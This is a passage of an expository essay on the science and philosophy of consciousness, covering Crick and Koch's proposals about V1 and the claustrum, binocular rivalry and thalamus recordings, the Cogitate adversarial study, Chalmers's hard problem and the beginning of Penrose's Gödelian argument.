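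The penumbra plausibly explains how seeing a hammer prepares someone to use one. It does less to explain the redness of red, since red could look different to two people who both associate it with ripe tomatoes and stop signs.

Crick and Koch also did not know what kind of activity crosses the threshold. They considered sustained rapid firing, synchrony, bursts, and firing by a special type of neuron, perhaps the cells that connect the back of the cortex to the front. Because they left so many possibilities open, no single experiment could refute the framework. Two narrower proposals they made in 1995 and 2005 were easier to test.

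### The case against V1

Crick and Koch (1995) argued in an earlier paper, *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?*, that primates are not directly aware of activity in the primary visual cortex, or V1. They reasoned that visual consciousness exists to make information directly available for reasoning and decisions, which areas at the front of the brain carry out. Anatomists knew of no direct connection from V1 to those areas in the macaque, and Crick and Koch tentatively assumed that humans lack one too. They therefore excluded V1 from the neural correlate of consciousness, and predicted that their hypothesis, if true, would eventually seem "completely obvious".

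The neurologist Daniel Pollen saw no reason why neurons involved in perceiving should have to communicate directly with neurons involved in deciding. The Times Higher Education review *Pilgrims on an unknown road* (1996) compared V1 to a mail boy who has never met the chief executive but may still have a soul, and pointed out that V1 also receives feedback from higher areas. The point about feedback became harder to dismiss after 2003, when Crick and Koch themselves made two-way signalling the mark of conscious vision. On that view, neurons in V1 could belong to a winning coalition without connecting directly to the front of the brain.

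The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, thought the argument treated two ideas as one. A mental representation is "access-conscious" if it is available for direct use in reasoning, reporting and acting. It is "phenomenally conscious" if an experience accompanies it. Block illustrated the difference with the hum of a refrigerator. When the hum stops, people sometimes feel that they had been hearing it all along without noticing it. Perhaps they experienced the sound before they had access to it.

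Block argued that Crick and Koch's conclusion is trivial if they meant access, because activity with no direct route to the decision-making areas is by definition not available for direct use. If they meant experience, he argued, the conclusion does not follow, because they had not shown that activity without such a route can't be felt. They had even suggested that visual consciousness might consist of activity reverberating between the thalamus and the lower layers of the visual cortex, and gave no reason why this should not happen in V1.

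Block nevertheless accepted their conclusion for another reason given in their paper. Neurons in V1 appear to respond to stripes too fine for people to make out. They also seem not to correct for changes in lighting, although the colours people see stay much the same when the light changes. Unless people are badly wrong about their own experience, what V1 registers differs from what they see. This argument is better because it compares neurons with experience without assuming anything about what consciousness is for. However, it applies to V1 as a whole, and some cells there might match experience more closely.

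### What neurons do during binocular rivalry

Neuroscientists can make the same comparison with binocular rivalry. When each eye looks at a different picture, people usually see the two pictures alternate every few seconds rather than blend, although neither picture changes. A neuron that keeps responding to a picture the person has stopped seeing cannot be sufficient for seeing it, but a neuron whose firing changes with what the person sees might be part of the correlate.

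Leopold and Logothetis, in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), trained two monkeys to press levers to report which of two tilted gratings they saw. To check that the monkeys were not pressing at random, the experimenters mixed in periods when both eyes saw the same grating, so that there was a right answer. The monkeys were correct more than 95% of the time in these periods. The length of time each percept lasted also varied much as it does in humans.

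They then recorded from 101 neurons in V1, V2 and V4. Logothetis had already tested area MT with Jeffrey Schall, using gratings that moved in opposite directions, and he later studied the temporal lobe with David Sheinberg, using pictures such as faces. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* summarises the results for the temporal lobe and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay in the thalamus. The share of neurons that followed the monkey's report rose along the visual pathway.

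| Area | Neurons whose firing changed with the percept |
|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | None detected |
| V1 and V2 | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4 | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT | 43% |
| Inferior temporal cortex | Most |

The percentages for the middle areas make the link with awareness look stronger than it was. Only 12 of the 68 neurons in V4 fired most when the monkey saw the orientation they preferred. Six fired most when that orientation was hidden, and the other eight whose firing changed had no preferred orientation in ordinary viewing. The figure for V1 is also uncertain, because Leopold and Logothetis could not reliably tell V1 from V2 and estimated that about half of the 33 cells came from each. But later recordings are consistent with it. According to *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?*, researchers have found that fewer than a quarter of V1 neurons follow the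 percept.

Visual after-effects support this account. Someone who stares at tilted lines for a while then sees vertical lines as tilted the other way. *Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) describes experiments in which such after-effects were just as strong when rivalry had hidden the first pattern for part of the time. The early visual cortex apparently keeps analysing a pattern when the person does not see it.

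The monkeys reported what they saw by pressing levers, which also required a decision, so some of the neurons might have been following the decision instead of the percept. Hesse (2020), in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, used a task that required monkeys only to direct their gaze, and worked out what they were seeing without any report. Neurons in the face-selective patches of the inferior temporal cortex still followed the percept. This makes them better candidates for a correlate of seeing a face, though they could still be responding to more important activity elsewhere.

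Brain imaging in humans complicates the case against V1. In functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, V1 activity follows the percept much more closely than it does in recordings from single neurons. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression* reports that in one experiment the change in V1 activity during rivalry was 28% as large as when the experimenters actually switched the pictures, while in others it was just as large. Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, found changes as large as those from a real switch even in the lateral geniculate nucleus, though they tested only three people.

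One likely explanation is that blood oxygen in a brain area depends on the signals arriving there as well as on how much its neurons fire. Feedback from higher areas could then change the MRI signal in V1 while most neurons there go on firing as before. If so, the critics were right that V1 receives information about what the person sees. But the same seems to be true of the geniculate nucleus, and few people would conclude that its activity is conscious. The imaging results show that V1 is more closely connected to perception than Crick and Koch's argument implied, but not that anyone experiences what happens there.

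### The claustrum

Crick and Koch's last paper together was about the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the inner surface of the cortex on each side of the brain. According to the Allen Institute, where Koch later worked, Crick told Koch that he was going into hospital but would take care of the revisions. He finished them a few days before he died in July 2004. On his last day he had a high fever and thought he was discussing claustrum neurons with Koch.

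The claustrum attracted Crick and Koch because of its anatomy. In *What is the function of the claustrum?* (2005), they noted that it receives signals from almost every region of the cortex and sends signals back to almost every region. In humans, its volume is only about 0.25% of that of the cortex. If consciousness depends on neurons scattered over the whole cortex, something may have to coordinate them, and *The claustrum's proposed role in consciousness* calls this coordinator a "conductor". The claustrum would combine information from different senses, so that a person who meets a barking dog experiences one animal rather than a separate sound and shape.

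To do this, information from different parts of the cortex has to meet inside the claustrum. Crick and Koch suggested that it travels through the sheet in waves, which pass from cell to cell through connections between their dendrites (the branches that usually receive signals) and through direct electrical junctions. *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum* reports that they also suggested the neurons there might be especially sensitive to the timing of their inputs, which brought timing back into their theory in a secondary role.

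The proposal is in slight tension with the 2003 framework, in which no single area of the cortex brings everything together. The two are compatible if the claustrum only coordinates the coalitions and does not hold what a person is conscious of. But Crick and Koch were again drawing a conclusion about consciousness from wiring, as they had with V1, and wide connections show only that a structure could act as a conductor.

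The most striking evidence in their favour came from one patient. *Electrical stimulation of a small brain area reversibly disrupts consciousness* (Koubeissi and colleagues, 2014) describes a 54-year-old woman with severe epilepsy who had electrodes deep in her brain. When the researchers passed a current through a contact between the left claustrum and the insula, a neighbouring part of the cortex, she stopped reading, stared blankly and did not respond to sounds or gestures. When they switched it off, she went on reading from the same sentence and remembered nothing of the interval. The effect returned when they repeated the test the next day. Stimulating other contacts within 5 millimetres did not have this effect, and neither did weaker currents at the same contact.

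The recordings showed no epileptic discharge that could explain the lapse. Activity in frontal and parietal areas became more synchronised while she was unresponsive. Her case therefore supports a role for something near the claustrum, but it fits poorly with the older idea that synchrony produces awareness.

*Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception, salience, sleep* (Atilgan, Doody and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons for caution. The electrode was close to the claustrum but not in it, and surgeons had previously removed part of the woman's temporal lobe on the same side. In 2019, Stephan Bickel and Josef Parvizi reported on five patients whose electrodes did reach the claustrum. Stimulation gave them odd sensations, such as hot flashes or pressure in the mouth, but none lost awareness, even when the current went to both sides at once. This is the better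 test of the claustrum, but it does not rule out the earlier result, because Koubeissi's group had used a stronger current for longer.

Koubeissi's group has since stimulated the claustrum in rats. In *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation* (2019), Kurada, Bayat and colleagues report that the rats did worse at a task requiring sustained attention, and worse still with stronger currents. Stimulating nearby areas had no significant effect. But a distracted rat may still be fully conscious, and Kurada and colleagues considered all the evidence, including their own, too weak to support a firm hypothesis about what the claustrum does.

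If the claustrum acts as a conductor, losing it should disrupt consciousness, so brain damage offers another test. Atilgan and colleagues collected 38 cases of damage that included the claustrum, 22 of them on both sides, and only eight patients had lost consciousness. Half had cognitive impairments and almost half had seizures. One man with Covid-19 developed damage to both claustra and became confused and aggressive, then recovered completely, although later scans still showed the damage. Patients whose surgeons had removed one claustrum along with a tumour also had no lasting impairment.

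These cases are strong evidence against the idea that consciousness needs both claustra intact. They are weaker evidence that consciousness is possible without any claustrum, because scans cannot clearly distinguish the claustrum from the nerve fibres beside it, and some of its tissue may have survived. A study of 171 combat veterans with penetrating head wounds suggests that the claustrum plays a smaller role in consciousness. Veterans with claustrum damage were no more likely than the others to have lost consciousness, but those who did stayed unconscious for longer.

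Research on sleep suggests a different role for the claustrum. In mice, it is more active during slow-wave sleep, and stimulating it makes much of the cortex fall briefly silent before becoming active again. Many of its outgoing fibres connect to inhibitory cells, which reduce the firing of their neighbours. Atilgan and colleagues suggest that the strong current in the 2014 case may have inhibited the cortex through these connections. If so, the woman lost awareness because the stimulation disrupted her cortex, which would have happened whether or not the claustrum normally coordinates what people are conscious of.

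Some recent findings fit the 2005 proposal. *Single neurons and networks in the mouse claustrum integrate input* (2025) reports that individual neurons respond to signals from more than one area of the cortex, and that mice with a silenced claustrum become less sensitive to stimuli that combine several senses. So the claustrum appears to bring information together, as Crick and Koch expected. But the mice could still perceive and act, and their reduced sensitivity to combined stimuli does not show that their experience was no longer unified.

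Other researchers have moved towards theories in which the claustrum supports attention and the control of demanding tasks. In 2022 a group at the University of Maryland School of Medicine compared the claustrum to an internet router that passes on commands from the brain's executive areas, and suggested that Crick may have been wrong. Members of the group have since extended this work to people in *The human claustrum supports cognitive networks* (Stewart, Cormie and colleagues, 2026), which links the claustrum to networks for tasks that depend on outside events and for tasks that people direct from within. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* (2026) states that there is little direct evidence that the claustrum is the hub of a unified percept.

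Wulff and Mathur (2026) say in *New functional insights from the monkey claustrum* that important questions remain about the claustrum's boundaries and organisation, and about whether its connections in humans go well beyond what studies of rodents would predict. Until neuroscientists answer the last question, experiments on mice and rats cannot settle whether the human claustrum does what Crick and Koch proposed.

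## What the search for neural correlates has found, and what a correlate explains

None of the candidates that Crick and Koch proposed has turned out to be the neural correlate of consciousness, and in 2023 Koch lost a bet with Chalmers over whether one would be found by then. The stake was a case of wine. Koch had bet in June 1998, when both were in Bremen for a conference, that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years (New Scientist, 2018). According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, the neural pattern had to be "clear", which left some room for disagreement.

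Koch conceded anyway. Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (2023) reports that the two men settled the bet in New York in June 2023. They then renewed it for another 25 years. In *Consciousness*, Murphy quotes Horgan, who hopes to live long enough to see Koch hand over "another case of wine" in 2048.

The bet was about the pace of neuroscience, not the hard problem. Chalmers, like Koch, expects particular brain processes to go with particular experiences, and he bet only that nobody would identify them in time. Even if Koch had won, Chalmers would still have asked why those processes come with experience.

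### Separating experience from report

Most searches for a correlate compare trials in which people see something with trials in which they miss it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles on recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, most of which use some version of this comparison. An experimenter may show a picture so faint that people see it only some of the time, or flash a picture and quickly cover it with another image, called a mask. If the picture is the same on every trial, a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials cannot come from the picture. In older masking experiments, the mask often came sooner or stayed longer on the unseen trials, so some of the difference in brain activity could have come from the change in timing.

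The difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials can still come from something other than experience. People are more likely to notice a faint picture when they are alert and attending to the right place, so some of the activity on seen trials is a precondition of seeing. After seeing the picture, they also decide what to say about it, remember it and press a button, and the brain activity behind these also correlates with seeing.

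Recordings during binocular rivalry show that the preconditions can start before a person reports a change in what they see. In one experiment, researchers could predict from neurons in the visual cortex which picture a person was about to see, up to 1.5 seconds before the person reported the change. In another, neurons in two frontal areas predicted the change earlier than neurons in the temporal lobe did.

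To remove the effects of reporting, researchers design experiments that don't require people to report what they see. In one method, people concentrate on a task in the middle of a screen and fail to notice shapes at the edge until the experimenter mentions them. In another, researchers infer what people are seeing from their involuntary eye movements. In a third, they present stimuli just above and just below the level at which people usually notice them.

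These designs do not remove every consequence of seeing, because people can still think about what they saw without pressing a button. The argument also depends on activity disappearing when people stop reporting, and a weak signal may seem to disappear because the instrument failed to detect it. Electrodes inside the brain reduce this problem because they pick up signals 10 to 100 times more clearly than electrodes on the scalp. But surgeons place them where they suspect epilepsy, which leaves large areas unsampled.

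### The front or the back of the cortex

The effects of reporting matter most in the dispute over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the cortex. The front of the brain is heavily involved in decisions, so researchers would expect it to be more active on trials where participants report seeing the stimulus, even if the experience depended entirely on other areas.

The best-known theory linking consciousness to the front of the brain is global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars compared consciousness to a blackboard through which the brain's specialised processors share information. In the neural version that Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, visual information becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the very front, is especially important to this broadcast.

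Koch changed sides when he adopted integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to this theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence its own state as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. A quantity called phi measures this power, and the theory's supporters expect it to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. Koch also changed his method. He and Crick had started from neurons and left the felt quality of experience for later, whereas supporters of integrated information theory start from features that every experience is supposed to have and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them.

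Some evidence favours the front of the brain. In two experiments that Stockart and colleagues describe, patients looked at faint striped patterns but could not prepare their answer for 650 milliseconds. The prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to patterns they later said they had seen. The delay rules out preparation for a particular movement, but the patients could have been deciding whether they had seen anything. Recordings from monkeys that did not report what they saw have also shown prefrontal activity that scans of people had tended to miss.

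Stockart's group obtained a different result in 29 patients. They trained a computer program to detect from brain activity whether a patient had just reported seeing a faint face. They then showed the patients faces at two strengths without asking for a report. The program could distinguish the stronger faces from the weaker ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, which contains areas that respond to faces, but not activity in the frontal or parietal cortex. The patients presumably saw the stronger faces more often. But because they weren't asked, the program may have been detecting the strength of the image rather than the experience of seeing it.

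Some recordings from dreaming sleepers also point to the back of the cortex. Researchers who favor this region believe it is enough for experience, but evidence that it is involved does not establish that. They would have to find experience that continues normally without any contribution from the front.

### A test designed by both sides

The Cogitate Consortium's study brought the two camps together. Dehaene, Koch and Tononi helped to design it, and Chalmers also took part. The two sides agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Scientists committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

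The results appear in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and were shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for a few chosen targets, and the analysis concentrated on the other pictures. Researchers scanned 120 participants with MRI, recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) and recorded 34 epilepsy patients through electrodes in their brains. The theories made different predictions on three points.

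| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Mainly at the back, and the front adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes |
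| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, throughout the experience | The specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

On the first question, the results for the kind of picture fit both theories fairly well. A computer program could tell faces from objects using signals from the implanted electrodes, with more than 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. The back of the cortex also clearly registered which way a face was looking, but the electrodes gave no sign that the prefrontal cortex did. That is a problem for workspace theory, because the participants could see this, and whatever people consciously see should be in the workspace.

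Workspace theory did worst on the second question. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory narrowly met the agreed standard. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, including only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still in view.

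Integrated information theory did worst on the third question. It predicted lasting gamma synchrony between early visual areas and the specialised areas, but they synchronised only briefly and at low frequencies. The planned analysis of the electrode recordings did not find the synchrony that workspace theory predicted either. Using a different measure, which they treated as exploratory, Ferrante and colleagues did find brief links between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theory predicted.

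Each camp published its own interpretation alongside the results. Supporters of integrated information theory can point out that the measure of synchrony used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This is a reasonable defence against the electrode data, but the magnetic recordings covered those areas in far more people and also showed no lasting gamma synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory can say that people stop thinking about an unimportant picture before it disappears, so its disappearance never enters the workspace. But the second burst was also missing for pictures that might have been targets, which people had a reason to watch.

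The study could not refute either theory outright, because it tested claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain, and a theorist can change those claims while keeping the central idea of integration or broadcasting. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the results can show only whether a proposed mechanism is missing when someone certainly sees something, but not how the brain differs when someone sees nothing. Clear pictures suit that test because a faint stimulus cannot explain a missing signal.

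The dispute had become bitter before the final paper appeared. In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The failure of one theory would do little to support the other, because there are many more. A 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and a broader count in 2024 reached more than 200, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the measurements are a bigger problem than the theories, because several theories make the same predictions at the level these methods can test. Recordings from single neurons might distinguish them better. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have planned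 a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, with Koch and Tononi again taking part.

### Recordings from the human thalamus

Both camps concentrated on the cortex, but some recent results come from beneath it. In 1990 Crick and Koch suggested that the thalamus might help select what people become aware of, and researchers have now recorded its activity while people detect faint stimuli.

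Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* summarises a 2025 study in *Science*, in which Hulin Zhao and colleagues recorded simultaneously from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five patients. The patients looked at faint striped patterns and had to wait before preparing an answer. About 200 milliseconds after a pattern appeared, the thalamus responded differently depending on whether the patient would report seeing it. This difference came earlier and was larger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, which connect widely with the cortex, than in the ventral nuclei. Activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei also seemed to drive prefrontal activity rather than the reverse.

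Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom belonged to the original team, write in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* that the study overturned the view of the thalamus as a mere relay and identified the "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. The study had only five patients, which is little evidence for such broad conclusions. The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik called the work one of the most elaborate investigations of its kind, but in a news article that Scientific American (2025) reprinted, she questioned whether the task had captured experience of the patterns or only attention to them. The word "gatekeeper" suggests a precondition for conscious perception rather than the perception itself, because a gatekeeper only controls what gets through.

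Other recordings make it less likely that the result is a chance finding in one small group. In seven patients, the intralaminar thalamus produced a distinctive electrical response about 250 milliseconds after a faint face appeared, but only if the patient saw it. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* describes recordings from people who felt faint vibrations on the palm while awake during brain surgery. Single neurons in the thalamus and the nearby subthalamic nucleus fired differently when people noticed the vibration. The patients answered aloud after a delay so that signals for moving the hand would not interfere.

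Recordings alone cannot show that the thalamus determines whether a person notices something. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) took a more direct approach, using focused ultrasound to alter activity in parts of the thalamus in healthy people. The study analysed the effects with signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect a stimulus from how readily they say they have. The distinction matters because a person who becomes more willing to answer "yes" may not be seeing any more than before.

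### Why are binding and storage experienced?

Chalmers argued in 1995 that the hard problem would remain even if one of these projects succeeded and researchers agreed on the correlate. His example was Crick and Koch's 40 Hz theory, in which the oscillations matter because they bind an object's features together and help to store the result in working memory. That could explain how the brain binds and stores information, but not why binding and storage should be experienced. Knowing about the oscillations would not help to answer that question, and they could be treated as a detail once it was answered. Chalmers also suspected that the brain binds some information unconsciously, in which case binding alone could not be the correlate of consciousness.

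The objection also applies to the later theories. In Crick and Koch's 2003 framework, a winning coalition keeps itself active and influences the rest of the brain, but one can still ask why winning should feel like anything. Chalmers asked the same question about Baars's workspace, since making information available throughout the brain is also a function. The same question would apply to a gate in the thalamus.

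Chalmers quoted a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed to forget about subjective feelings for the time being, because they "may not have a scientific solution", and to study visual awareness instead. By "awareness" Koch meant abilities such as saying that there is a cup on the table and reaching for it, so Crick and Koch's theory was at least aimed at the problem it could solve. Chalmers did not accuse them of claiming to have solved the hard problem.

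### How Crick and Koch answered

Crick and Koch's general answer was that nobody can tell in advance what an explanation of the correlate will make clear. They pointed out that people once found it incredible that dead molecules could make a living bacterium, and that this objection now sounds hollow. Perhaps neurons are so much more elaborate than most people imagine that we misjudge them in a similar way. Chalmers's reply to the comparison with life applies here too, because people were puzzled by what living things could do. Still, Crick and Koch did not claim to have the explanation already, and the history of biology gives scientists some reason to keep looking.

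Crick and Koch also split the hard problem into three questions. Why do people experience anything at all? What gives an experience its particular quality, such as the blueness of blue? Why can't anyone fully convey an experience to someone else? They thought they could answer the third.

For a person to describe a colour, the brain has to pass information from the visual areas to the areas that control speech, and neurons recode it at each stage. The signal that reaches the speech muscles is related to the original activity but not identical to it. Differences between colours survive the recoding, so a person can say that red is not orange and is closer to orange than to green. Crick and Koch concluded that people can communicate only how their experiences relate to one another, not what an experience such as seeing red is like in itself.

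Chalmers thought that this was largely correct, and that a good account of what people can and cannot say about their experiences would help with the hard problem. But he classed explaining this as an easy problem, because the brain of a zombie in his thought experiment would recode its signals in the same way, and the zombie would be just as unable to describe red. Crick and Koch's explanation of why people can't put the experience into words would therefore hold whether or not there was an experience.

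Crick and Koch used a similar idea to answer a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red, and Chalmers takes this to show that the physical facts leave something out. Crick and Koch replied that Mary's brain had represented words and ideas about colour but never colour itself. This is a plausible account of why reading cannot give her the experience, and a materialist can accept it. But it does not answer Chalmers's question of why representing red in the visual system feels like anything.

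For the two harder questions, Crick and Koch suggested starting with meaning, which they traced to the effects neurons have on other neurons, as they did in their later account of the penumbra. If damage cut the outgoing connections of neurons that respond to a particular face, the neurons would still respond to it, but the person would see a face without recognising it and would have "much less experience". Crick and Koch thought the hard problem might look entirely different, or even disappear, once scientists understood how networks produce meaning.

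Chalmers saw a dilemma in this proposal. If meaning consists of a neuron's links to the outside world and its effects on other neurons, then neuroscience can probably explain it, but that explanation would not show why anyone experiences it. If meaning already involves experience, then explaining meaning would explain experience, but neuroscience is much less likely to be able to do so. Crick and Koch's own example also suggests that meaning and experience are separable to some extent, because the patient who does not recognise a face still sees it. Meaning may well affect what an experience is like without being the reason the experience exists.

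### Is the correlate simply the experience?

The strongest materialist reply is that no link between brain activity and experience is needed. If seeing red is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H2O, then there are not two things to connect. In Papineau's example, a historian can explain how people found out that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, or why he used two names, but there is nothing to explain about why Twain and Clemens were the same person.

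Chalmers answers that even the fact that Twain is Clemens, like the fact that water is H2O, could be deduced from a complete physical description of the world by someone who understood the names. He thinks the identity of an experience with a brain process could not be deduced this way, so he compares it to a basic law of nature. In his view, materialists who rely on such an identity are in effect adding a new law without admitting it.

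The first modern identity theorists, Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart, saw the difficulty in the 1950s and tried to make the identity derivable by analysing what words for experiences mean. On their analysis, to have an orange sensation is just to be in the kind of state that orange things usually cause. If that is all the words mean, neuroscientists can establish the identity by finding the state. But the analysis defines the experience by its causes and leaves out how orange looks, so it returns to the view that there is only a function to explain.

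Later materialists have a better answer, which explains why the derivation fails. People think of water through a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills lakes", and facts about molecules can fit that description. They think of pain by having had it or imagining it, which does not describe what pain does. No amount of physical information would then lead from the idea of a brain process to the idea of pain, even if both were ideas of the same thing, because the gap would lie in how people think about it.

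Chalmers objects that this requires a strange kind of necessity. Philosophers who follow Kripke accept that some other clear liquid could have filled the lakes, but say it would not have been water. Chalmers thinks a similar redescription cannot rule out zombies, because their world would still lack experience however it was described. Materialists therefore have to say that the zombie world is impossible even though it involves no contradiction under any description, and he knows of no other case like that. They can reply that they should not expect a precedent, because in no other case do people know a state by being in it.

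Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, adds that the gap between physical and experiential concepts never plausibly explained why people feel there is a problem. If he is right, the feeling that something is missing has another source and is poor evidence that something is missing.

The materialist reply therefore succeeds as a defence, because it shows that experience could be a physical process even if nobody can derive one from the other. It also keeps the advantage of letting feelings cause actions. It does less well as an explanation, because the identity itself has to be accepted without one. Chalmers remarks that a materialist of this kind would end up with a theory of the same form as his own. Both would look for regular connections between brain processes and experiences and reduce them to a few simple principles. The materialist would call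 these principles identities and Chalmers would call them laws, and no experiment on the correlate could show who was right.

### What a perfect correlate would deliver

Suppose researchers found that people see a face exactly when a certain loop between the thalamus and the visual cortex is active for a fifth of a second, and that switching the loop on or off always started or stopped the experience. Doctors could then look for that activity in patients who cannot speak or move. Anaesthetists would know what to suppress, and physiologists could match differences between experiences to differences in the loop. Chalmers regards this kind of work as essential to a theory of consciousness, though he thinks such a theory must also address the hard problem.

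The discovery would still leave open which feature of the loop matters. In a healthy human brain, the same cells, timing, broadcast of information and high value of phi might always occur together. Experimenters could separate some of these by stimulating or blocking parts of the loop, as long as people could report the result. They could not run the same check on an octopus, which cannot report what it experiences and whose brain may broadcast information without having anything like the human loop. Levine raised the same problem with imaginary aliens that have hydraulic nervous systems. To decide whether the octopus sees anything, researchers would have to know which feature of the human loop makes its activity an experience, and they could not learn that from a correlation found only in people.

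## Penrose's argument that mathematical understanding is not computation

Penrose thinks that no computer could do everything a conscious brain does, whereas Crick and Koch hoped that brain-like machines would make consciousness less mysterious. Penrose's evidence comes from mathematics rather than neuroscience. He argues that when mathematicians understand why a statement must be true, they do something that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, the physics of the brain must include a process that no computer could simulate.

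Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, recalls how he came to this view. As a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, he was close to believing that the mind is a computer. He had vaguely heard of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel and worried that it might put some mathematical truths beyond human reason. Then he sat in on a logic course and came to the more encouraging conclusion that the theorem showed people can always go beyond a fixed set of rules, as long as they can trust those rules.

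### Algorithms and formal systems

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that a person or machine can carry out by following fixed rules without judgement. Some computations stop with an answer and others run for ever. A computer searching for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never stop, and anyone can see why with a little thought. Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never stops. Many mathematical conjectures have this form. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, amounts to the statement that a computer will never finish searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes.

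A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is one example. A computer could list all the theorems of a formal system by generating every possible proof. Logicians can also convert any program that outputs mathematical statements into a formal system whose theorems are those statements, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on computers.

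A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. The logician Solomon Feferman gives an example in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, one of the reviews that Penrose was answering. Suppose someone adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new system is unsound because it proves this axiom, but it is still consistent.

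For P-sentences, however, consistency is enough to guarantee that whatever the system proves is true. Suppose a system that includes basic arithmetic proved that a computation never stops, when in fact it stops after a million steps. The system could also prove that the computation stops, by working through the million steps, so it would be inconsistent.

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a true statement, G(F), that F cannot prove.

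1. Give every formula and every proof in F a number. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, and it takes only routine calculation to check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula that another number encodes.
2. Write a formula with a blank in it: "No number encodes a proof in F of the formula that results from putting __ into the blank of formula number __." The same number goes in both places. This formula has a number of its own, c.
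3. Put c into the blank. The result is G(F). It concerns the formula that results from putting c into the blank of formula number c, which is G(F) itself. So G(F) is true exactly when F cannot prove G(F).

If F could prove G(F), some number would encode the proof. F could verify this by calculation and so prove that G(F) is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

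This reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional itself. But according to Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove that it is consistent. So a person who claims to see that G(F) is true, when F cannot prove it, has to know that F is consistent. Most of the dispute over Penrose's argument is about how anyone could know this.

### Lucas and *The Emperor's New Mind*

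The Oxford philosopher John Lucas was the first to publish a detailed argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961).

1. Every machine is a concrete version of a formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

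Turing had proved a similar theorem that applies directly to computers and has a much easier proof. Looking back on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it shows that the formula is true as well as unprovable, and he thought questions of truth bear on the nature of the mind.

The trouble is in step 3. Given a full description of a machine, Lucas could write down its Gödel sentence, but he would know it was true only if he knew the machine was consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book on the subject, thought Lucas had confused two statements. One is the everyday statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent, and the other is the enormously complicated statement about numbers that Gödel's theorem would yield for a complete formal description of those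 methods. Someone could be sure of the everyday statement without knowing whether the complicated one was true.

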